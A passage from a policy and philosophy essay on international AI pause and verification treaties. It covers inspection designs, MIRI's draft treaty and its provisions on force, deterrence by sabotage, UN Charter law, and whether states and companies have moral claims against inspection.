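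*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a third design, in which developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the process. The auditors would assess how dangerous a model is and how well its developer guards it, whereas Daley's secretariat would mainly establish that a large training run was taking place.

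The designs also differ in who does the inspecting. The parties inspect each other in 95 per cent of the bilateral treaties in Uppsala University's (2026) dataset. Institutional inspectors appear in 4.9 per cent of bilateral treaties but in 47.4 per cent of multilateral ones, where hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate. Daley's joint secretariat would therefore be unusual between two states. It would make more sense if other countries joined. Governments would also find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated.

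### What governments and companies have accepted so far

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which AI employees published on 28 July 2026, asks for tools to slow AI development but does not specify verification. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* identifies those tools as verification technology, which would allow the two countries to slow down without naively trusting each other. So the letter supports the research that an agreement would need, but leaves its terms open.

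Amodei's September essay includes a form of verification. Its first step is to embed evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since admitted them, each on its own terms. The later steps, coordination within the industry and cooperation between governments, are proposals with no agreed checks.

Companies would have trouble taking the second step alone. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, warns that American courts could treat a pact to slow development as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. A company can on its own decide to admit an evaluator, but it may need the government's help to make its restraint conditional on its rivals' restraint. In the payoff table, unconditional restraint yields nothing if the other side builds.

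In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he also asked Congress to require audits and embedded evaluators, because voluntary measures by individual companies were not enough. Such a law would subject every developer in the United States to the same checks but would not cover developers in China.

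The US and Chinese presidents decided in Beijing in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. After their September summit, the White House announced a further meeting by November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Neither the dialogue nor the channel, as announced, includes verification.

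The two governments may not have much information to share through the channel. No federal law requires American AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and the White House Accord sets no reporting deadlines, according to the Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. In China, several agencies share oversight of AI, and many of the best technical experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models. Each government would first have to learn what its own companies are doing, and the reporting rules needed for that would also help an inspectorate later.

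The November agreement between Trump and Xi on military AI included no verification, and the APEC summit in Shenzhen that month produced none either. Xi called for a global AI body at the summit, but Trump opposed global rules.

Canada, France and four other countries signed a "Paris call" with ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which agreed to allow some independent testing of their models. The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

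### Whose consent a data centre needs

Agreement between the United States and China would not open every important site to inspection, because many large data centres involve several countries. In the hypothetical case introduced earlier, Suden has joined the inspection treaty and Norland has not. Halvard, the Sudenese company, could build a data centre in Vesland, another treaty member, and rent it to Norland's defence ministry.

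Vesland decides whether inspectors may enter, because the building stands on its territory. Suden can order Halvard to produce its records, possibly including those it keeps abroad. The CLOUD Act of 2018 already lets US authorities demand data that American providers store in other countries. Norland may object if inspectors read its files, and Halvard may have promised it secrecy, but by default Norland cannot keep inspectors out of a building in Vesland. A state that stays out of the treaty and rents its computing from members has therefore lost much of its ability to refuse inspection.

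A data embassy could restore that ability. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important state registers in a data centre in Luxembourg, so that its government can keep working if an attack destroys the systems at home. Luxembourg's officials may not search or seize the data, or enter Estonia's part of the building without Estonia's permission. Ordinary diplomatic law did not clearly cover a room of servers, so the two governments created this protection by treaty.

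Saudi Arabia has proposed something similar for AI. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025, would create three kinds of hub. In the first, a foreign government could run a data centre in Saudi Arabia for its own use, under its own law and with immunities negotiated with Riyadh. In the second, a company could run one under a foreign state's law if both governments agreed. In the third, a foreign state's law could govern the content that customers keep with an ordinary Saudi provider, and Saudi courts would help carry out that state's court orders.

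If Vesland gave Norland's ministry immunities of the first kind, inspectors would need Norland's consent as well as Vesland's. If Norland refused, Vesland would have to break either its promise to Norland or the inspection treaty. The treaty could prevent this conflict by forbidding its members to grant immunity to any site with more than a certain number of chips unless the guest state also accepts inspection. This rule would hardly affect Estonia, which stores registers in Luxembourg and does not train large models there.

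Arms control offers a precedent for getting consent from several states at once. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. Because the American missiles were based in Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, the United States signed a separate agreement in which those five countries consented to Soviet inspections on their soil. An AI treaty would need similar consent from the countries that host large data centres, and Daley likewise expects a real regime to depend on states that host chips and cloud services.

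### When states withhold or withdraw consent

The main objection to relying on consent is that the states most in need of inspection may have the best reasons to refuse it. Such a state might never sign, or it might sign, learn what it can about its rivals, and leave when a decisive lead comes within reach. Treaties usually allow withdrawal after a period of notice.

American politics makes consent hard to obtain even from a willing government. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, told Shapira that a treaty was a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to approve it. He expects Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after a deadly AI accident, and he warns that the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown does not yet exist. According to Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from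 AI disaster*, the Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats after the November elections. If they all supported a treaty and every senator voted, it would still need 11 Republicans and a president willing to ratify it. An agreement approved by ordinary majorities in both houses, like the first US-Soviet agreement to limit strategic missiles in 1972, would be easier to pass but would also need a president who wants it.

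Advocates' first answer is that reciprocity discourages states from leaving. If one state leaves, the others may resume building too, so it gains only a head start. A long notice period, with inspections continuing throughout, would shorten that head start. Reciprocity also gives states a reason to sign, because a state that refuses inspection can't expect to see its rival's data centres or benefit from the rival's restraint.

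Governments could also make leaving the agreement less rewarding by controlling which chips are made. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that, for perhaps ten years, manufacturers stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Two of them explain the proposal in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Once the older chips were out of use, a state that left the agreement would have little hardware for a race. Members of the group estimate in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that training far beyond today's leading models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The plan needs the consent of the few countries that control chip production, and it would increase the value of any old chips that a state had hidden.

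The other answer is to proceed in stages. Suppose the two states in the payoff table divide their bargain into five equal steps, and each learns after every step whether the other has complied. A state that cheats on the first step gains 0.4 but loses 0.4 on each of the four remaining steps, because its rival stops cooperating. A state that cheats on the last step has no later cooperation to lose. Each state can foresee this and has less reason to comply on the step before, so a staged agreement works better without a fixed end. It also works only while no single step gives either state a decisive lead.

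The early steps can be small enough to need very little trust. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, recommends preparing the technical work even while a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. CISS suggests that contacts between experts could rebuild the minimum trust needed to manage risks, and that governments should keep this work separate from their competition over capabilities. Daley wants laboratories, chip makers and government agencies to test what candidate systems detect and what they leak, starting with parallel national exercises if necessary. He points to an international group of scientists who spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test-ban treaty's verification system, and thinks AI needs much shorter cycles. Governments could then move to declarations, shared records and finally visits.

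Reciprocity and staging can help states that prefer mutual restraint but do not trust each other. They offer little to a state like Norland that would rather race. Norland's neighbours would bear the risk while waiting for it to change its mind.

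## The case that no state or company may opt out

Opponents of any opt-out think Norland's neighbours should not have to wait. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to ban superintelligence now "[i]nstead of waiting for another warning shot". Such a ban has to apply to states that never agreed to it, so its supporters need an argument that doesn't rest on consent.

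### Four premises

1. Superintelligent AI built anywhere, with anything like present methods, could kill or disempower people everywhere.
2. A rule with exceptions would not prevent this, because whoever was exempt could build it.
3. Without inspection, nobody can tell whether a developer keeps to the rule.
4. Protecting everyone from such a danger matters more than anyone's claim to keep inspectors out.

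If all four are true, nobody may develop advanced AI uninspected.

The first premise is the most disputed. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome", but many researchers consider it far less likely, and some doubt that present methods will lead to superintelligence. The word "everywhere" is less disputed, since a system that could overpower one country's army and police would probably not stop at that country's border.

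For the second premise, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These are guesses about reaching today's frontier, and nobody knows how far beyond it superintelligence lies. Exempting a country with no large data centres would add little risk at first, but developers could then move there, as shipowners register ships in countries with lax rules. The premise also applies better to a ban on superintelligence, which a single breach could defeat, than to most regulation. A safety test that covers 95 per cent of AI products, for example, still protects most users.

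The third premise is fairly safe for large projects, although a small team with better algorithms might escape inspectors too. The fourth is a moral claim, and someone could accept the other three but reject it. Even all four together do not settle what others may do to a state that refuses. An argument that justifies cutting off its supply of chips may not justify bombing its data centres.

### What members of MIRI's draft treaty would accept

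Article I of the draft forbids all parties from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, defined as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because a developer can't prove in advance that a new model will stay below that level, the draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says the model is for. Its technical body can authorise exceptions, such as for medicine or self-driving cars, but accepting inspection would not entitle anyone to build superintelligence.

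The United States and China are at first the only members of the Executive Council. They govern the agreement by consensus, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. They also appoint that body's head, fund its regular budget and can amend the treaty by mutual agreement. Other parties may recommend amendments, but the council can ignore them. The technical body must share everything it learns with the two governments, and the draft gives no other government this right.

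Because the council decides by consensus, the treaty is weakest against its two strongest members. A single council member can block a challenge inspection by objecting. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it. The treaty's Article XI, on disputes, has the same gap. A party accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't resolve the complaint, the council can order closer monitoring, make the party give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action, but presumably not against a council member that objects.

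Companies have no seat in this system but cannot opt out of it, because Article I obliges each party to stop forbidden development by anyone within its jurisdiction. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 suggests what a national law might look like. It would permanently ban superintelligence, allow the government to dissolve companies that break the ban, and imprison individuals for up to 20 years, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. The bill would also require the government to seek international agreements on AI safety standards, and the Hong Kong news site thinks this may mean restrictions on countries that don't join. The Democrats' victory in November revived interest in the bill, but its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress and would need President Trump's signature or enough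 votes to override his veto.

### What states outside the treaty would face

Only parties could own or operate AI chips that might, if unsupervised, contribute to superintelligence. Articles V and VII require parties to keep these chips at declared sites under continuous checks. Under Article VI, the technical body should normally refuse any sale of AI chips or chip-making equipment to a non-party. Sellers would also need its permission to supply non-parties with any other chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including the processors in phones, laptops and many cars. A state that refused inspection could therefore lose much more than AI. It could still rent monitored computing in a party's territory, although Scher and colleagues note that parties could end that too.

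A government that wanted to withdraw would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to put its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment under the council's control, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the withdrawal clauses they could readily find in earlier treaties.

Article XII permits what the draft calls protective actions. If there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is developing superintelligence, or is about to, any party may respond with cyber operations, the seizure of chips or a military attack on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, the party should first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action has to be necessary and proportionate, may not be used to annex territory or change a government, and must end when the threat ends. The acting state publishes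 its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop.

A state that refuses an inspection will find it hard to rebut the evidence against it, though refusal alone is not a ground for attack under Article XII. A party needs no permission before it attacks. The Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards, presumably by consensus, so the United States could bomb a data centre in Norland and then block a finding that the attack was unnecessary.

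A ban does not have to include such an article. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty with the same limit on training, under which governments would report suspected violations to the Security Council and settle disputes among themselves peacefully. The draft leaves inspection rules to later negotiation. In *Persuasion* three years later, Miotti suggested export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against states outside a ban, and did not propose military force.

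MIRI's draft borrows its structure and some of its wording from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but demands much more.

| | NPT | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives up the technology | Every party except five nuclear powers | Every party |
| States that never join | No duties under the treaty, but nuclear material they import from parties must be under safeguards | Normally no AI chips or chip-making equipment |
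| Notice of withdrawal | 3 months | 12 months |
| Equipment after withdrawal | No duty to surrender it | Surrendered or disabled |
| Force | The treaty authorises none | Any party may use it as a last resort |

The two treaties differ because the NPT can survive failures. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all obtained nuclear weapons, but the treaty still limited how many countries did. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence would be comparable in danger to a large nuclear war, so their treaty must prevent even one. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) concludes that the comparison with non-proliferation is inadequate and describes the parties as a defensive military coalition, like former enemies who unite against an urgent common threat. Wartime allies usually know who their enemy is, however, while the United States and China would mainly suspect each other.

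*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) argues that traditional arms control is ill-suited to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. One of its alternatives is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments have debated a rule without exceptions before. In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. The proposal for international ownership came from a US government report of March 1946, which concluded that inspection alone could not make nationally owned plants safe, because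 the same plants could serve peaceful and military purposes.

Baruch added a demand for swift penalties and "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", so the Soviet Union could not have used its Security Council vote to shield itself from punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones. He refused to give up the veto. Soviet officials also objected that an authority with a Western majority could interfere in the Soviet economy. In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then stalled in the Security Council. In 1947 the Soviet Union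 offered periodic inspections of nuclear plants but still rejected international ownership. It tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any terms, since his own bomb project was already under way. Even so, Baruch's refusal to allow a veto was an obstacle, because he was asking the weaker side to trust a system that its rival's friends would control. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by giving both rivals a veto. That should make it easier for them to sign, but it gives up what Baruch considered essential, the absence of a veto.

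Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* is closer to Baruch's idea of common ownership. It proposes one international AGI project with a legal or practical monopoly, intended to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The project is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. A monopoly would face the same enforcement problem if a state wanted its own project.

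### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) assumes that rivals will not trust each other enough for a treaty of this kind. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state tried to gain permanent dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Since each state can expect this, none should try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers. Their strategy combines deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states, and with economic and military competition.

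Deterrence by threat of sabotage needs no world authority and nobody's consent. It also gives a state less protection when it refuses inspection, because its rivals may assume the worst about a project they can't see. Deterrence works badly without some inspection, since a threat can restrain a state only if others are likely to notice its project in time, and a mistaken threat can start a crisis over a harmless project. It also depends on power, and Norland's neighbours may have too little to sabotage anything. They would then rely on a larger state that cares more about its own security than about their hospitals.

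MIRI's draft relies on similar threats. Scher and colleagues say deterrence is central to whether their agreement would work, and they note that gathering chips in declared sites makes them easier to monitor and to disable. A government reading Article V would see that the register it must submit to inspectors could also serve as a list of targets.

### The law on force against a refuser

MIRI's draft treaty could not by itself oblige Norland, which has not joined it, to admit inspectors. The treaty's members could refuse to sell Norland chips if their trade agreements allowed it, and most of those agreements contain security exceptions. To go further, the members would need a basis in the UN Charter.

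The UN Security Council offers the clearest way to bind every state. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can order inspections, impose sanctions and, if those are inadequate, authorise force. Its orders bind all UN members, even those that haven't joined a particular treaty. In 2004, for example, Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. The Council could treat uninspected AI development in the same way.

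Such a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. A permanent member can veto a resolution directed at itself, because the Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain does not apply to Chapter VII. If Norland were an ally of Russia, Russia could veto the resolution to protect it, even if the United States and China agreed.

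Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another without the Security Council's authority. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if carrying out the threat would be, so even a public warning that a state will bomb any uninspected data centre may break the rule. Whether a cyber operation counts as force depends largely on its effects. One that wrecks a power station probably does, while one that only slows a training run may not, though it may still violate the target state's sovereignty.

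Article XII of MIRI's draft claims a right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and says that it may have to be used pre-emptively. Article 51 preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an imminent attack. They often cite the case of the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed on the American side of the Niagara River in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, argued that self-defence required a need "leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 because it feared that Iraq would later build a nuclear weapon, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter.

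Supporters of Article XII could reply that superintelligence leaves no safe later moment to act. Some lawyers count a last opportunity to act as part of imminence. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, listed it in 2012 among the factors states should consider, although he was writing about armed groups. If Norland's ministry were about to use its model against hospitals, and deaths were likely, Norland's neighbours might have a good claim of self-defence. Their claim would be much weaker while the model was still in training. It would be weaker still if the danger were an accident, because a system that escapes its makers' control is a disaster but not obviously an attack by their state.

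International law also recognises a plea of necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation if it did so to avert a grave and imminent peril. The plea might cover the breach of a trade agreement, but it cannot excuse aggression.

Article XII adds that parties will not treat one another's protective actions as aggression. A state can consent to foreign force on its territory, but it is doubtful whether consent given years earlier would justify an attack that its government now opposes. The clause does not change Norland's legal position, because Norland never consented to it. The law thus gives opponents of opting out considerable room to apply economic pressure. They can also seek compulsory inspection through the Security Council, but any permanent member can veto it. On most readings, the law forbids the unilateral attacks that MIRI's draft would allow.

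### War and error about the risk

Critics object that a treaty meant to save lives could start a war. Scher and colleagues answer that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to use limited force anyway, and that writing down the conditions for using it makes deterrence clearer and misuse harder. That is plausible between members, but a non-member has not promised to regard an attack as protective and may retaliate if it has nuclear weapons.

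Suppose a refuser's project has a 1 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe, and that an attack would remove this risk but carry a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war. The attack would reduce the expected harm only if the AI catastrophe were more than five times as bad as the war. Someone who expects extinction, and counts all the people who would never be born, may think it is. But in practice the figures would be guesses made by the same state that was deciding whether to attack.

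The draft's supporters may be wrong about the risk altogether, but they have a good reply to that charge, which is that governments can end an unnecessary halt while nobody can reverse extinction. Scher and colleagues also point out that researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, which is a reason to set limits early. This reasoning supports inspections and training limits better than bombing, because deaths from a mistaken strike cannot be reversed either. The draft's presumption about unauthorised training makes such a mistake more likely, since a state could be secretly training a large but harmless translation model.

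### Lost benefits

A halt lasting decades would harm people even if the fears behind it were justified. If more capable AI would have found a cure for a disease ten years sooner, people would die in the meantime. MIRI's draft reduces this harm by letting people keep using existing models and by encouraging research on particular applications, such as drug discovery. But it would still prevent more capable general systems, which may offer the largest benefits.

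Scher and colleagues want to lift the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving the control problem and there are safeguards against misuse. But both council members would have to agree that these conditions had been met. If one expected to fall behind after the halt, it could withhold its consent indefinitely, and the other could only wait or begin to withdraw.

### Surveillance and rule by two powers

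The draft would also give governments new powers over individuals. States would have to punish people who did forbidden research, and the ban would also cover teaching and publishing it. A footnote suggests that governments consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. An authoritarian government could use such rules against researchers it already wanted to silence.

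Scher and colleagues accept that their system could be abused, and would limit abuse through multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency. But they think the present course is more dangerous for freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This argument assumes that somebody could control a superintelligence, which MIRI doubts. It therefore gives people who expect superintelligence to be obedient a different reason to fear it. It does less to reassure a Chinese or American researcher whose own government would enforce the rules.

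For other countries, the main worry is that the United States and China would govern everyone's AI. Scher and colleagues argue that the small council reflects where AI power lies and can decide quickly, and they expect other powerful states to negotiate for seats. States without bargaining power would still have to accept amendments they couldn't vote on.

Middle powers might set their own conditions. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union admit AI companies to their combined markets only after safety tests and independent audits. A company could still refuse, but it would lose those customers. The plan would not stop a military project like Norland's, which has nothing to sell, but these countries could carry it out without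 force and without the consent of the United States or China.

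## Whether states and companies count morally as people do

Suppose a coalition sends inspectors into Norland's data centre against the Norland government's will. The inspectors count the chips, read the sensors and leave. Nobody gets hurt, no secrets leak, and no Norlander is worse off. If the coalition has still wronged someone, it has wronged Norland itself, or wronged Norlanders without harming them in the ordinary sense.

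The same test can apply to a company. Suppose Suden replaces the inspector who worked for Halvard's competitor with one who has no such ties. The new inspector enters over the managers' protests and does no damage, but Halvard still complains that she should have respected its refusal.

Real inspections are seldom so clean, and Norland's model endangers hospitals abroad. Setting both facts aside for now makes it easier to see whether a state or company has any claim of its own that outsiders should weigh against those facts.

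### Vattel's comparison of nations with free people

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, in *The Law of Nations* (1758), gave the comparison between states and people its classic form. He called a nation a moral person with an understanding and a will, because it has its own affairs and interests and its members deliberate and decide together. He pictured nations as free persons in a state of nature, without a common government. Because nobody may rule a free person without her consent, he concluded that no nation may rule another. A nation would lose part of its liberty, he wrote, if others claimed "the right of inspecting and regulating her actions". He meant oversight of a nation's conduct in general, but the phrase is well suited to a government that wants to turn away AI inspectors.

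Vattel also thought nations equal whatever their size, just as "[a] dwarf is as much a man as a giant". That works as a rule about legal status, but not as a measure of moral weight. Nauru has about 12,000 people and India more than 1.4 billion, so if the two states mattered equally, each Nauruan's share would be over 100,000 times each Indian's. People can also create states and companies without adding to the population, as when the Soviet Union became fifteen states in 1991. Anyone who thinks that groups count morally as people do has to explain why registering ten companies doesn't give their owner ten extra claims.

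Vattel himself warned against simply putting nations in the place of individuals, because a state is very different from a human being. He also held that a nation is free to act as it chooses only if it respects other nations' enforceable rights, and he allowed force against a nation that attacks the common safety. A state that relies on Vattel to keep inspectors out therefore has to accept these exceptions too.

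A harder problem is that a nation, unlike a person, has no single mind, so somebody has to decide what counts as its will. When a nation "judges for itself", its government does the judging, and comparing the nation to a person does not show whether that government speaks for anyone else.

### Walzer on a people's common life

In *The Moral Standing of States*, the American philosopher Michael Walzer (1980) based a state's claim to sovereignty on its people instead of its government. He was replying to four critics who had accused his book on just war of protecting states at the expense of individuals. He said his real subject was the political community that usually underlies a state. In his view, its members have a right to live in a community with a history and to express their inherited culture through institutions they work out among themselves. The government is only their instrument,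 and they may rebel if it turns against them.

Walzer argues that foreigners know too little about another people's history and loyalties to judge how well their government suits them. Foreigners should therefore presume a "fit" between people and government and stay out. Even if a tyrant has no claim to his subjects' obedience, foreign armies must keep away. The presumption fails if the government is massacring, enslaving or expelling large numbers of its people, or if a nation within the state is in active revolt. Foreigners may also enter a civil war to balance another power that has already joined it, but they may not invade to end what he calls ordinary oppression.

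Walzer's main example was Nicaragua. The Sandinista rebels lost their first campaign against the Somoza dictatorship in 1978 and won their second in 1979. In between, they gained allies by committing themselves fairly explicitly to the kind of government they would set up. Walzer argues that if a foreign army had rescued them in 1978, it would have cut this bargaining short. The foreign state and the rebels it favoured would have chosen Nicaragua's institutions, and Nicaraguans would have lost something even if the resulting government had been decent.

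Walzer's argument gives only limited protection to a state that refuses inspection. He was writing about military intervention, and he says in a footnote that he doesn't mean to exclude every use of diplomatic and economic pressure. His argument would forbid an armed coalition to fight its way into a data centre, even in a dictatorship, but it might well allow the coalition to stop selling chips until the government admits inspectors. Counting chips also doesn't change a country's constitution. To use the argument against inspection, a government would have to show that its AI programme is part of its people's common life, which is difficult for a hacking model that a ministry has kept secret from them.

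### Luban and Beitz on the people inside the state

The philosopher David Luban, one of the four critics, replied in *The Romance of the Nation State* (1980) that the unified nation-state is a myth that glosses over class conflict, violence and repression. On this view, the absence of protest is poor evidence of "fit" if people are afraid to protest. Luban held that each person's basic right to security and subsistence matters most, and that outsiders may breach a state's sovereignty to protect that right.

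Walzer had already offered a partial answer, arguing that soldiers and police officers come from families and villages and will not fight long for a regime that has no social support. That was reasonable in 1980, but the argument would be much weaker if a government could replace many of its police with automated surveillance.

Charles Beitz, another critic, attacked the comparison between states and people directly. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), he argued that rules for states must ultimately rest on the rights and interests of persons, so a national interest matters only because of the people whose interests it serves. For this reason, he found "national survival" ambiguous. Nearly everyone accepts it as a strong reason if it means that citizens stay alive, but if it also covers an economic advantage or a cultural tradition, it has to be weighed against other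 considerations. A minister who refuses inspectors in the name of national security should therefore explain whether the secret protects Norlanders' lives or only the ministry's lead in hacking.

If Luban and Beitz are right, the clean inspection wrongs nobody, or at most a few people in minor ways. It doesn't follow that outsiders may inspect whenever they like. Most inspections carry some risk, and a general rule that requires consent may protect individuals better than letting governments decide case by case. Walzer makes the related objection that rights settle who gets to decide. If every violation of individual rights permitted outsiders to act, the officials of foreign states would be the ones acting. That is a good reason to care who sends the inspectors, and an individualist can accept it without believing that Norland matters for its own sake.

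### Claims that belong to a people

Some philosophers seek a middle position in which groups have claims of their own but only people ultimately matter. They disagree about which groups have such claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the traditional distinction between a nation, often an ethnic or cultural community, and a state, a political body with a high degree of sovereignty.

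In *National Self-Determination* (1990), Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz started from the nation and described what they called encompassing groups, whose culture shapes many important parts of their members' lives. People usually grow up in such a group, belong to it without having to qualify, and think of themselves partly as members. Their self-respect suffers when others despise or ruin the group, and self-government can protect them from that. The group holds the claim to self-government, because no single member's interest would be enough to justify a new state, but self-government is valuable for what it does for the members. Margalit and Raz also required that a new state be likely to respect its inhabitants' fundamental interests, and that measures be in place to prevent grave damage to the just interests of other countries.

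On this account, much depends on whether an inspection humiliates people. Inspecting every large data centre in the world in the same way humiliates nobody, but if inspectors visit only one nation's sites, its members may reasonably feel that others regard them as criminals, even if the inspectors are polite. Philosophers also disagree about whether self-determination requires full statehood. Scots and Quebeckers govern many of their own affairs without a state, so it isn't obvious that a nation needs the power to turn away every foreign inspector.

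Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman defended the state's claim in *A Liberal Theory of International Justice* (2009). To see their argument, suppose Sweden annexed Norway tomorrow without bloodshed, protected everyone's rights as well as before and gave every Norwegian a vote. Each Norwegian would then have one vote among roughly twelve million instead of one among roughly four million. Neither vote has much chance of deciding anything, so no individual would lose much power over her own life. Yet most people would think Sweden had done something seriously wrong. The wrong is hard to explain by adding up the small losses of individual Norwegians.

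Altman and Wellman conclude that a legitimate state has a claim to self-determination that does not reduce to its members' individual claims. They call a state legitimate if it adequately protects its own people's human rights and respects everyone else's. Its members achieve this together, and outsiders who overrule the state fail to respect them for that achievement. A dictatorship that jails its critics has no such claim, so Altman and Wellman give it less protection than Walzer does. A democracy that treats its voters well can also lose the claim if it violates foreigners' rights.

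Anna Stilz, in *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019), puts more weight on what citizens think of their institutions. She argues that people have an interest in being joint authors of the institutions that govern them. Without that, they live under an alien power, even if it treats them well. The Allies, for example, had strong grounds to remove the Nazi government and to rule western Germany for a time after 1945. But they would have wronged Germans by ruling permanently, however well, once Germans were able and willing to run just institutions.

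Citizens can share authorship without agreeing on every decision. A Norlander who voted for the losing party may still regard the parliament as hers. But outsiders can take citizens' acceptance of their institutions as real only if those citizens are free enough to criticise them. Secrecy also weakens the claim to shared authorship. People can sensibly let a parliamentary committee oversee military secrets, but if the ministry has hidden its model from parliament too, it is hard to see how Norlanders are its authors.

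### Companies that decide and companies that matter

Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that companies can belong to the moral community on the same footing as human beings, with the rights and duties of moral persons. He held that a company can have intentions of its own because it has an internal decision structure, consisting of an organisation chart and rules for recognising which decisions are the company's. On this view, Halvard has refused an inspector if its board votes to refuse her, following its procedures and the company's established policy, but if the head of security turns her away because he dislikes her, the act is his own. French later preferred to call companies moral actors.

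*Group Agency* (2011), by Christian List and Philip Pettit, gives a more exact account of how a group can have a mind of its own. Suppose Halvard's policy is to refuse an inspector only if she might leak secrets and a leak would cost more than the fine for refusing. Three directors vote on each of these two conditions.

| | Might she leak secrets? | Would a leak cost more than the fine? | Should Halvard refuse? |
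|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for refusing and a majority still votes against refusing. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule avoids such contradictions in every case if it gives all members equal weight and settles every question by the same standard. A board that wants to stay consistent therefore has to treat some members or some questions differently. It might, for instance, vote only on the two reasons and accept whatever follows. Halvard would then refuse the inspector although two of its three directors think it should let her in, so the refusal would be Halvard's in a sense that goes beyond what most directors want.

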